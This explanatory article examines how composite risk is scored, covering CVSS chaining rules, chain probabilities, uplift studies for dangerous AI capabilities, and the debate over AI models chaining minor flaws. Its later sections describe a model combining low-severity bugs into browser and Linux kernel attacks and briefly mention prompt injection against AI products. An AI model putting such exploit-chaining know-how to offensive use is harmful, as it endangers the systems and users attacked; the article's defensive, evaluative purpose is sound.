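# Scoring composite risk: when minor capabilities combine into serious harm

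## Severity, risk, chains and uplift

Composite risk is the risk of a harm that occurs only when several things combine. It is hard to score when each part is rated minor on its own but the parts together do serious damage. The assessor then has to decide how to score both the parts and the whole. If the parts keep their minor ratings, people who read the ratings won't foresee the serious harm. But if every part takes the rating of the whole, most parts will be rated serious, because almost any part belongs to some bad combination, and the ratings will no longer help anyone decide what to deal with first.

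Security teams face composite risk when an attacker uses several small software flaws one after another to take over a system. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face it when a model gives a little help with each step of a harmful project. In either field, an analyst can add up the scores of the parts, judge the whole by its hardest step, or map the routes that lead to the harm. Comparing these methods requires some terms that the two fields do not always use in the same way.

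### Severity and risk

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *vulnerability* also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, but the disputes over scoring mostly concern software.

Severity is how much harm a flaw would cause if someone used it, regardless of how likely that is. Risk also accounts for the likelihood. NIST's glossary entry *risk* collects more than two dozen definitions from government standards, and the most common defines risk as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. Risk can be calculated as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success. A severe flaw that nobody tries to use has an expected harm of zero.

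The standard severity score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its owner is FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Under the rules in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst fills in eleven base metrics, and the answers give a base score from 0 to 10. Five of the metrics describe how easy the flaw is to use:

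- Attack vector: whether the attacker can strike from across a network, only from a neighbouring network, only through access to the machine itself, or only by touching the hardware.
- Attack complexity: whether the attacker has to get round built-in defences.
- Attack requirements: whether success depends on conditions in the target that the attacker does not fully control, such as timing.
- Privileges required: whether the attacker needs no account, an ordinary account or an administrator's account.
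- User interaction: whether some other person has to do something, such as open a file.

The other six describe how bad the result is. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the service stops) as none, low or high, once for the flawed system and once for any other systems affected. FIRST then sorts the scores into bands. Scores above 0 but below 4 are low, those from 4 to just under 7 are medium, those from 7 to just under 9 are high, and those of 9 or more are critical.

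Both groups of metrics affect the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives a score of 9.3 to a flaw that lets an attacker take full control of a device over the network without an account or a user's help. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives 8.5 to a flaw that is equally damaging to the system but that only someone with an ordinary account on the machine can exploit.

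CVSS scores are based on expert opinion. According to the User Guide, FIRST's working group sorted some 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and ranked them from those comparisons using Elo, the algorithm used to rank chess players. The group set the boundaries by averaging five members' judgments of where each severity band should begin and end, then spread the ranked sets over the scores available within each band. A CVSS score therefore reflects a rank order. The procedure doesn't establish that an 8.0 is twice as severe as a 4.0, and neither score is a probability.

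The base score measures severity only, because FIRST's rules assume the worst answer to most questions about likelihood. The analyst assumes that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and that the target runs in whatever configuration the attack needs. If nobody has supplied information about real attacks, the score is calculated as if attacks were already under way. Yet the Consumer Implementation Guide reports that only three to five percent of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, have known exploits. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, which publishes base scores, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Its staff rate a flaw 10.0 if the vendor announces it without giving any details, so even the highest score doesn't necessarily mean high risk.

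An organisation that runs the software can adjust the score for its own situation with two further groups of metrics, one for the current threat and one for the local environment. In the Consumer Implementation Guide's example, the 9.3 flaw drops to 8.7 behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if there is also an intrusion prevention system. FIRST considers the fully adjusted score "much closer" to risk, but the score can still omit the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life.

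Another scoring rule is that analysts should count only the outcome they can confidently expect an attacker to reach with the flaw being scored. Suppose a stranger can trick a web server into revealing the administrator's password. The stranger might then log in and take over the machine, but the analyst does not know whether a login page is within reach, so FIRST tells the analyst to score only the loss of confidentiality. This is sensible for a single flaw, but it means the score leaves out any further harm an attacker could do by combining that flaw with a second one.

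### Chains, gates and two rules of probability

A chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur. CVSS rates individual flaws, although FIRST offers optional guidance on combining them. To reason about a whole chain, an analyst needs AND-gates, which are points in a model where every listed step must succeed, and OR-gates, where any one of several routes is enough. A chain is an AND-gate whose steps come in order. Real attacks usually mix the two gates, with several ways to complete a given step.

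For required steps, the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each step's success rate has to be measured among people who passed the earlier steps, because it can differ from the rate for the whole group. Suppose half the people who attempt a two-step chain are skilled and pass each step nine times in ten, while the other half pass each step one time in ten. Over the whole group, each step has a success rate of 0.5, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25. But nine out of ten people who pass the first step are skilled, so the success rate on the second step among those who reach it is 0.82, and the chain's success rate is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. An analyst who measured the two steps on separate groups and multiplied the results would therefore underestimate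 the chain's success rate. The same method can overestimate it if the first step uses up money or attracts attention that makes the second step harder.

For alternative routes, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from one:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P(route 1)) × (1 − P(route 2)) × …

If an attacker can try three routes that each have a 0.1 chance of working, and the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271. The chance stays near 0.1 if the same obstacle blocks all three routes or if the attacker can make only one attempt.

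Harm is very unlikely if it requires a few unlikely steps to all succeed (an AND-gate), but likely if there are enough unlikely routes and any one of them can cause it (an OR-gate). Readers can't tell which gate applies from a list that only rates each part.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with a stated baseline without it, but organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute focused on misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. The paper also argues that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse, and prefers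 the neutral term "treatment effect". This matters for chains because a model that helps with four steps but misleads its user on the fifth may give no uplift overall.

An uplift figure means little without its baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the usual baseline is people using existing tools such as internet search. The Forum's reason for this comparison, given in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), is that safety frameworks are most useful where a model adds marginal risk rather than just replacing equally good tools people already have.

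Existing tools keep changing, though, and developers fix the baseline at different points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the versions it compared, OpenAI measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured against a baseline without generative AI. The choice of baseline can change how large a model's uplift appears. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a task with 2021 tools, 25 percent with last year's model and 30 percent with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but 5 over last year's model. A developer that always compared a model with its predecessor could find a minor increase every time while the total uplift kept growing.

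An uplift study measures the difference a model makes by comparing the results of a group that works with it and a group that works without it. In the strongest designs, participants are randomly assigned to the groups. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of novices who attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with or without a model, to test how much access raises their success rate. A study may cover one step or the whole sequence, and the two approaches can produce different results.

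Keeping the second group free of AI has become hard. Search engines now have AI built in, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, points out. This contamination usually makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

The way researchers report uplift also affects how large it looks. They can describe a rise from 1 percent to 4 percent as a fourfold increase or as a gain of three percentage points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, both older models, but readers can't tell from these ratios how often people succeeded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect near zero can hide large gains in one subgroup,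 which is a problem when the concern is about a few capable people.

Developers use such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. Help comes in degrees, but a model either reaches a threshold or doesn't, so someone has to decide how much partial help is enough to reach it.

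### Two ways for help to be minor

Gains that might seem minor on single steps can compound. If a project has five required steps and a person has an even chance of passing each one they reach, the project succeeds about 3 times in 100. A model that raises each chance from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the project's success rate to nearly 8 in 100, about two and a half times as high.

Help with a step can also have little effect on the final result for two reasons. The model may barely improve the person's chance of completing that step, or it may improve that chance a lot while the person still cannot complete another required step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the second case. Information from a model may not be enough to create a biological threat if the person has no laboratory and no access to dangerous materials. The Forum therefore treats its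 threshold for help to non-experts mainly as a signal to assess further or add safeguards.

A hypothetical project with two required steps shows the difference. Without the model, the person has a 0.20 chance of completing the first step, which is the only step the model helps with.

| First step with the model | Second step | Whole project without the model | Whole project with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
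| 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0090 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

While the second step is nearly impossible, the project's chance of success stays under 1 percent with either the weak or the strong helper. A trial of the whole project with 100 people in each group would average less than one success in any group, so it could hardly distinguish the two helpers. A trial of the first step alone would distinguish them easily. Once the second step is available from another source, such as a purchase, an accomplice or different software, the weak helper raises the project's chance of success by less than two percentage points and the strong one raises it by 56.

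Not every model that gives strong help deserves a serious rating, because some missing steps stay missing for decades. A developer that ignored those steps would restrict a model over harms that almost nobody could cause. The rating has to depend on who might supply the missing step, and how soon. The same goes for the software flaw that scores 8.5 because the attacker first needs an account on the machine. Under FIRST's rules, the metric does not cover how the attacker gets the account, which could be through another flaw.

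## How vulnerability scores treat a chain, and why this is disputed

FIRST's example of a chain uses the same flaw, which scores 8.5 and requires an ordinary account on the machine. In the User Guide, FIRST describes its advice on chains as guidance for analysts and "not a formal metric", so a vendor can fully comply with CVSS without ever publishing a score for a chain. The advice predates version 4.0, as FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* also has a section on chaining.

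### FIRST's rule for combining scores

An analyst who describes a chain has to name the flaws in it and list each one's score, and may then score the chain as a whole. If an attacker can use one flaw only after using another, FIRST accepts a combined score based on the least restrictive entry conditions and the worst impact among the flaws.

The example has two flaws, A and B, and a chain, C. FIRST publishes the metric values for all three, and its calculator converts them into scores.

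| | Who can use it | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | Someone with an ordinary account on the machine | High on all three | 8.5 (high) |
| Flaw B | Anyone on the network, if a user of the machine unwittingly takes part | Low on all three | 5.3 (medium) |
| Chain C (B, then A) | Anyone on the network, if a user of the machine unwittingly takes part | High on all three | 8.7 (high) |

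Flaw B lets an outsider run code on the machine but do little damage. Flaw A gives any local user full control of the machine. An outsider can use B to gain a local user's access and then exploit A, so the chain has B's entry conditions and A's damage.

The chain scores only 0.2 more than flaw A, so a team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first would reach A early even without the chain score. The chain score matters more for B, which is a medium flaw on its own but is the first step in an attack rated 8.7. Once the team has fixed A, this chain no longer makes B more serious than a medium flaw.

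FIRST's wording and its example don't quite agree. Flaw A needs no help from a user, so an analyst who picked the least restrictive answer to each question separately would record that the chain needs none either, and would score it 9.3, which is critical. FIRST's example keeps B's entry conditions together, including the user's part in the attack. This is the sensible reading, since nobody can start the chain without B, but two analysts who both follow the guidance could put the same chain in different severity bands.

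An analyst often knows that an attacker could use a flaw as one step among several, but not which other flaws a given customer has. In that case, FIRST suggests naming the general types of flaw that often occur together, which warns customers but gives attackers little useful detail. If the analyst knows of particular flaws that attackers combine, or very likely will, a machine-readable list of them can accompany the score.

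### What a chain score leaves out

The number of links has no effect on the score. If eight more flaws came between B and A, the chain would still begin like B and end like A, and it could still score 8.7. Yet if an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting past each link, a two-link chain succeeds 64 percent of the time and a ten-link chain about 11 percent.

The chain's score also leaves out the difficulty of the later links. If flaw A also required the attacker to get round a built-in defence, A's own score would fall, but the chain would still score 8.7 because its entry conditions come from B. No metric records how reliably an attacker can get from one flaw to the next.

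The CVSS base score is lower for a single flaw that is hard to exploit, but a chain's score is not lowered for the difficulty of any step after the first. FIRST could reply that CVSS measures severity and leaves likelihood to others, though this would be more convincing if the base score ignored difficulty altogether.

These omissions make long chains look worse than they are, but the rule can understate the severity of chains made entirely of minor flaws. It gives a chain the worst impact found among its parts. This works in FIRST's example because A is already a severe flaw and B only provides access to it. If every part causes low losses on its own, the rule rates the chain's impact as low too. The score is then at most 6.9, the top of the medium band, even if the parts together give an attacker full control of the machine. An analyst who wants a higher score has to set the rule aside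 and rate the final result as though one flaw had caused it.

A case from the operating system OpenBSD comes close to this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe two programming errors found by Mythos Preview, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026. The first error is typically harmless, and the second is in code that normally never runs. But the first makes it possible to trigger the second, which lets a remote attacker crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues treat the pair as one vulnerability, so an analyst would rate the crash. If two teams had found the errors separately and catalogued them as two entries, each might have scored close to zero, and the chaining rule would have combined two negligible impacts into another negligible impact. The score can therefore depend on whether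 those who report a problem count it as one flaw or two.

### An early proposal to score the sequence

In 2012, analysts following the CVSS documentation had to ignore interactions between flaws. LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results (Part II)*, a post from that year about tests in which hired specialists attack a client's systems, objects to this rule. Its example is a network that sends passwords unencrypted and also lets a machine read its neighbours' traffic. Either weakness alone might deserve a middling score, but with both, the network is in effect broadcasting its users' passwords.

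The post offers two remedies. The simpler one is a new environmental metric, "Coexistent Vulnerability", which an analyst would set to low, medium or high depending on how much a neighbouring flaw worsens the one being scored. In the password example, setting it to high would move both flaws into the high-risk range.

The more ambitious remedy is a fourth group of metrics, called "Sequence", that would apply to a set of flaws instead of a single one. A tester would start from a result of the test, such as the theft of the target data, and record only the flaws it depended on. Each of those flaws would then get an additional score for the risk of the whole sequence. Since the tester has already carried out the attack, nobody has to guess whether the flaws can be combined. But a flaw on a route the tester never tried gets no extra score. The neighbour metric would cover more of those flaws,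 along with many that nobody could combine.

FIRST did not adopt a sequence group. Version 4.0 has a fourth group, but it holds supplemental information and doesn't change the score. FIRST does let others write extensions that add metrics and adjust the final score, provided that the result stays between 0 and 10 and the existing formulas don't change. Someone could therefore write an extension that scores sequences, although FIRST only advises on extensions and does not officially approve them.

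### Two flaws in Palo Alto Networks firewalls

In November 2024 Palo Alto Networks disclosed two flaws in its firewalls that an attacker could use one after the other. The first, CVE-2024-0012, lets anyone who can reach a firewall's management page act as its administrator without logging in. The company's advisory, *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, scores it 9.3 and names the second flaw, CVE-2024-9474, as one the attacker could use next. The second flaw lets an administrator gain higher privileges, and the company scored it 6.9.

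Others rated the first flaw just as severely. Under the older CVSS 3.1, the National Vulnerability Database gave it the most severe value on every base metric but one, according to the copy of the record in AKAOMA's *CVE-2024-0012 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024). Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2024-0012* lists the resulting score as 9.8. Attacks began before the flaw had a CVE number. The timeline published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that the company revised the severity of its first bulletin on 14 November and assigned the number on 18 November. According to the advisory, the company raised the severity because it had observed attacks.

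FIRST's chaining rule would barely change the score here. The first flaw is already as easy to exploit as the scoring system allows, and it has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the chain would also score about 9.3. A team fixing the highest-scoring flaws first would have started with the right one.

The 6.9 score holds up less well in this case. It is reasonable for the second flaw alone, since an attacker who must already have an administrator's account to use it has a great deal of power over the firewall anyway. But while the first flaw remained open, any stranger who could reach the management page could get that power. A team that put off fixing all its medium flaws would have been relying on the need for an administrator's account, which no longer kept attackers out. This problem is narrower than the one critics of single scores usually have in mind,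 because one flaw in the chain was critical from the start.

The customer's network setup affected the score more than the chain did. If only one approved machine can reach the management page, the company's score for the first flaw drops from 9.3 to 5.9. That 3.4-point drop is larger than the 2.4-point gap between the two flaws' scores. Palo Alto Networks wrote that the vast majority of its firewalls already followed recommended practice, so for many customers the critical flaw may have been a medium one.

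### An experiment with US Marine Corps staff

People may rate single flaws too low because they do not have chains in mind, in which case seeing a chain should raise their ratings. *Scoring Vulnerabilities After Seeing a Chained Vulnerability Demonstration* (Robinson, 2024) tested this on cybersecurity professionals in the US Marine Corps. The participants used the CVSS calculator to rate individual flaws before and after a demonstration in which several flaws combined into a more severe attack. Robinson compared a treatment group with a control group, and both with the published CVSS 2.0 and 3.0 scores. The study was quasi-experimental, which normally means that the researcher did not assign people to groups at random. Robinson lists a first version under April 2020, well before AI models could chain flaws.

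The treatment group made no statistically significant change to any of its scores. The control group raised two scores, both for common types of website flaw. Cross-site request forgery went from 7.5 to 9.0, and cross-site scripting went from 8.3 to 9.0. Robinson describes these as moves from medium to high, although in FIRST's current bands both go from high to critical.

Robinson's explanation is that the treatment group gave higher scores overall. This is plausible, since a high starting score has little room to rise on a scale that stops at 10. It also means that the groups differed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the demonstration. The demonstration is unlikely to explain the control group's rise, which may only reflect rating the same flaw a second time. The study doesn't support the idea that seeing a chain changes how experts score its parts, but it does show that one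 group's score for one flaw can move by 1.5 points between sittings.

It is also unclear what the right answer was, because under FIRST's guidance a chain gets its own score and the parts keep theirs. Participants who saw the demonstration and kept their scores the same were following that guidance.

### The argument that AI has made low scores misleading

In 2026 the old complaint about single scores acquired a new premise. Luke Stephens, who runs a security consultancy, set out the argument on the website of HackerOne, a company that sells help with sorting vulnerabilities. As Stephens, in *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, presents it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

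1. Attackers usually break in by combining unremarkable flaws, but severity scores rate each flaw alone.
2. Until recently this was tolerable, because combining flaws took skill and time, and attackers saved the effort for targets that were worth it.
3. AI models can now do the combining quickly and cheaply.
4. A team that fixes its flaws in order of base score will therefore leave open many of the flaws that attackers are going to combine.

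The claim that attackers combine unremarkable flaws rests largely on the experience of penetration testers. Stephens describes finding three flaws in a web application in one afternoon. Individually, they would have been rated medium, low and informational. Together they yielded credentials for the client's cloud systems, and the final report contained one critical finding. FIRST's chaining rule could have underrated this chain. The combined score could not have exceeded 6.9 unless one of the flaws had a high impact and had scored lower only because it was hard to exploit.

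Elze (2026), who writes for the security firm TrustedSec, gives a different account of ordinary break-ins in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. Elze cites published incident reports in which intruders mostly got in through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed remote access and weaknesses that the victims already knew about. Intruders do combine these, so Elze's account is compatible with the first premise. But stolen passwords and badly divided networks have no CVSS scores. If those are the usual links, rescoring minor software flaws would not affect most chains.

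Elze and Stephens disagree about what to do now, but they agree that the scarcity of skill used to give some protection. In Elze's words, the industry "has been leaning on inefficiency more than it wants to admit". Nobody in this exchange has measured how much protection that scarcity gave.

The claim about AI has better evidence. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a trial of Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of internet applications, and Anthropic had given it early access to the model so that it could find and fix flaws. Its engineers ran about fifty copies of the model at a time, each searching for one type of flaw in one part of the code. Other agents tried to disprove their findings and, for flaws in shared code, also checked whether an outside attacker could reach them.

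Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system, and they found a fair number of the same flaws but could not combine them. A typical earlier model would identify an interesting flaw, explain why it mattered and stop. Mythos Preview could combine low-severity flaws, the kind that ordinarily go unnoticed in a backlog, into a single more severe attack. It also wrote and ran code to check that the attack worked.

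Cloudflare's trial is close to a direct test of the premise, because the same system ran on the same company's code and the main change was the model. But Cloudflare is describing its own trial, and it sells defences of the kind it recommends in the same post. It gives no count of the chains and no scores for the flaws in them, so readers can't tell how often the model turned minor flaws into critical attacks.

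In its own report, Anthropic says that the model in one case wrote a web browser attack that used four vulnerabilities in a row. It also says that the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The kernel's maintainers have since fixed those flaws.

Carlini and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's script engine into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The experiment tests whether a model can exploit a flaw, which chaining requires, but not whether it can combine several flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*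 also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Two more details in Anthropic's report bear on whether skill is still scarce. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. The search that found the OpenBSD errors took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the errors cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

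The model also failed at times, so easier chaining does not make every minor flaw a usable link. It found a flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from the computer they run on, but it could not build a working attack from it. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw could conceivably serve as a link in a chain.

Stephens also cites HackerOne's figures for flaws in AI products, which are weaker evidence. Reports of prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text makes a model disobey its operator, rose by 540 percent in a year. Reports of AI systems with more permissions than they need rose by 233 percent. Stephens's explanation of how an attacker might combine such flaws is believable. But the figures count reports of single flaws, and reports would also rise if more companies deployed AI products and more people tested them.

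### Replies from defenders of single scores

FIRST never offered the base score as a way to decide what to fix first, and Stephens says so. Stephens criticises teams that prioritise fixes by base score alone. Others made this criticism long before AI could chain vulnerabilities. Slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) call patching by base score "a bad investment". On this view the scores are fine, but teams should combine them with information about real attacks and the organisation's own systems, as FIRST has always advised.

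Few teams can fix every vulnerability, so they need a way to choose which to fix first. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), which proposes a framework for setting priorities, argues that traditional comprehensive approaches are no longer sustainable, partly because security professionals are in short supply. A directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recommends setting priorities by risk rather than severity alone, with fixes in as little as three days for flaws that meet criteria such as known attacks or exposure to the internet.

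But the remedy doesn't fully address the point about chains. In CVSS 4.0 the threat metrics can only lower a score, so threat data can't raise flaw B from 5.3 towards its chain's 8.7. In FIRST's firewall examples, the environmental metrics also lower the scores.

Two other common tools outside CVSS are the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Stephens objects that both treat every flaw separately. The objection is a little too strong for the catalogue, since a minor flaw can be listed because attackers used it as one link in an attack. But it is listed only after the attack has had its first victims. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on a similar list, kept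 by the security company VulnCheck, was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

Another reply is that raising the score of every flaw that might belong to a chain would make the ranking less useful, because most flaws never cause harm. VulnCheck found 495 flaws that attackers used for the first time in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in those months, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the team has time to fix 100. If all 1,000 have the same high score, the team is picking at random and will fix one or two of the 14 on average. Needless fixes can also do harm. When Cloudflare let the model write its own repairs, a few of them removed the original flaw but quietly broke something else.

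The 1.4 percent is a ratio of two counts, not the chance that attackers will use a particular new flaw. The 495 include flaws published in earlier years, and attackers will use some of the newer ones later. CyberScoop reported a narrower figure from VulnCheck's data: attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent. Both figures count only attacks that somebody noticed.

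Garrity takes the numbers as a sign that the alarm about AI is greater than the evidence justifies. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10 percent. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the overall ratio. If AI had made minor flaws much more dangerous by the middle of 2026, one might have expected attackers to use more of them.

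Still, this is only a weak test of Stephens's argument. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only in April, and only to a limited group of defenders, so few attackers can have had anything like it for most of the period. Garrity also expects that the results could change as such models spread. Whether AI discovered a flaw also has little to do with whether AI can chain it, since a model can combine old flaws that people found years ago. A better test would be to sort the exploited flaws by severity and see whether the share rated low or medium is growing.

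Stephens wants teams to rank a minor flaw higher only when it completes a route through their own systems, preferably one that a tester or a model has shown to work. The ranking objection is weaker against this proposal than against a broader one. The ranking could even become more useful, because flaws that nobody can exploit in that environment would move down the list. Elze similarly argues that the flaws that matter are the ones an attacker can reach as part of a real attack, with an effort that is worthwhile to the attacker.

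The vendor that publishes a base score cannot make that judgment. In FIRST's example, flaws A and B could belong to products from two different companies, neither of which knows which customers run both. An 8.7 for the pair would be right only for those customers, so the score has to come from someone who can see all the flaws in one place. That person may also find that the best response is to fix neither flaw immediately. Cloudflare recommends designing software so that a flaw in one part cannot give an attacker access to the others, which breaks the chain and also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet.

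## Adding up the scores of the parts

A team that can see all the flaws in its system still needs a way to combine the flaws' scores into a judgment about the whole system. The quickest way is to do arithmetic on the published scores. In *Gotta Catch 'em All*, Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues (2023) sorted the methods for combining CVSS scores into three families: arithmetic, attack graphs, and Bayesian networks, which are graphs in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. They found no widely accepted method and wrote that the official CVSS documentation proposes none. This overlooks FIRST's guidance on chains, although that guidance covers only flaws used one after another, not all the flaws in a system.

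### Sums, averages and maxima

For flaws with scores s1, s2 and so on up to sn, the common arithmetic methods are:

- Sum: s1 + s2 + … + sn
- Average: (s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n
- Maximum: the largest of the scores
- Weighted sum: w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wn × sn, where the analyst picks each weight w to reflect how much that part matters

A sum grows with every flaw, so a large network nearly always looks worse than a small one. An average stays between 0 and 10, but minor flaws pull it down. One flaw at 9.3 and nine at 2.0 average 2.7, which is in the low band, and repairing one of the minor flaws raises the average to 2.8. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) warns that both averaging and weighting can obscure critical vulnerabilities. The maximum depends only on the worst flaw, so a system with one flaw at 9.3 gets the same score as a system with fifty.

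Weighted sums also turn up inside single scores. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2012) give the formula from version 2 of CVSS in *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics*:

Base score = (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5) × f

Here f is 0 if the flaw has no impact and 1.176 otherwise. If f were always 1.176, a harmless flaw that anyone could exploit would score 2.9 for ease of exploitation alone. In a weighted sum, a high value in one term can make up for a zero in another, so version 2 multiplies the sum by zero when a flaw has no impact.

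### The 2023 formula

Longueira-Romero and colleagues describe two ways that combining scores arithmetically gives misleading results. Many flaws that are harmless on their own can add up to a score that looks serious, which they call "exploitable by quantity". One critical flaw can also make the whole system score as critical even though nobody can exploit the flaw in that system. They call this "exploitable by criticality", and it is most common when the system's score is the maximum of its parts' scores.

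Their own proposal starts from a formula in MAGERIT, the Spanish government's method for risk analysis. It combines two scores, a and b, like this:

Combined score = 10 × [1 − (1 − a/10) × (1 − b/10)]

The analyst then combines the result with each further score in the same way, and the total can't exceed 10. This is the OR-gate formula, with each score divided by ten and used as a probability, so it treats the flaws as alternative routes rather than steps in a chain.

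Before combining the scores, the analyst multiplies each one by four correction factors:

- Functionality: 1 if the flaw affects something the system does, 0 if not.
- Context: 1 if an attacker could exploit the flaw where the system is installed, 0 if not.
- Depth: 1 for flaws at the entry point and less for flaws further in, down to 0.25 at the fourth layer of a four-layer system.
- Exploit: from 1.25 for a theoretical exploit to 2 for an automated one, or 0.5 if its status is undefined.

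Longueira-Romero and colleagues tested the method on OpenPLC V3, open-source software for the controllers that run industrial machinery. They assumed that the installation was isolated and that the attacker was an insider without physical access to it. The software had five known flaws, all in two shared libraries, with scores from 7.5 to 9.8. The correction factors ruled out one flaw because it affected nothing the system did and another because exploiting it required local access. The factors lowered the other three scores from 9.8, 8.1 and 7.5 to about 6.1, 2.5 and 2.3.

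The final score was 9.1. According to the paper, it would have been 10 without the corrections. Longueira-Romero and colleagues conclude that the method adjusted the scores correctly, because 9.1 is below both that figure and the highest single score, 9.8.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Combining the three corrected scores with the formula above gives 7.8. The method has one more step, which divides that result by the average of the original scores (8.6 here) and subtracts the answer from 10:

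10 − 7.8 / 8.6 = 9.1

The subtraction makes the final score rise as the danger falls. A system with nothing to exploit scores 10. If OpenPLC's developers repaired the worst of the three remaining flaws, their score would rise from 9.1 to about 9.5. The 10 the paper reports for the uncorrected scores seems to be the figure before the subtraction. After it, the uncorrected score is 8.8, so the corrections made the system look slightly worse. The equation is unlikely to be a misprint, because it produces the published 9.1, and an earlier version of *Gotta Catch ’em All* (2022) has the same equation and result.

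Without the last step, the method at least moves in the right direction, from 10 for the uncorrected scores to 7.8 for the corrected ones. Most of that improvement comes from the correction factors, which are judgments about one installation that an analyst could make without combining any scores. The depth factor comes closest to dealing with chains, but it always lowers the score of a flaw deep in the system, even if another flaw has given the attacker a way to reach it. The test covered one product and wasn't compared with real attacks or expert ratings, so it couldn't have shown whether 7.8 or 9.1 was the better answer.

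### Cases that arithmetic gets wrong

FIRST's example of a chain is a convenient test. In it, flaw B (scored 5.3) gives an outsider the access needed to exploit flaw A (scored 8.5). The table compares this chain with three invented cases. The last column uses the MAGERIT formula with every correction factor set to 1.

| | Sum | Average | Maximum | MAGERIT formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten flaws at 3.0 that do not connect | 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
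| Flaws A and B, which connect | 13.8 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Flaws A and B on machines that do not connect | 13.8 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Two flaws at 3.0 that together give full control | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

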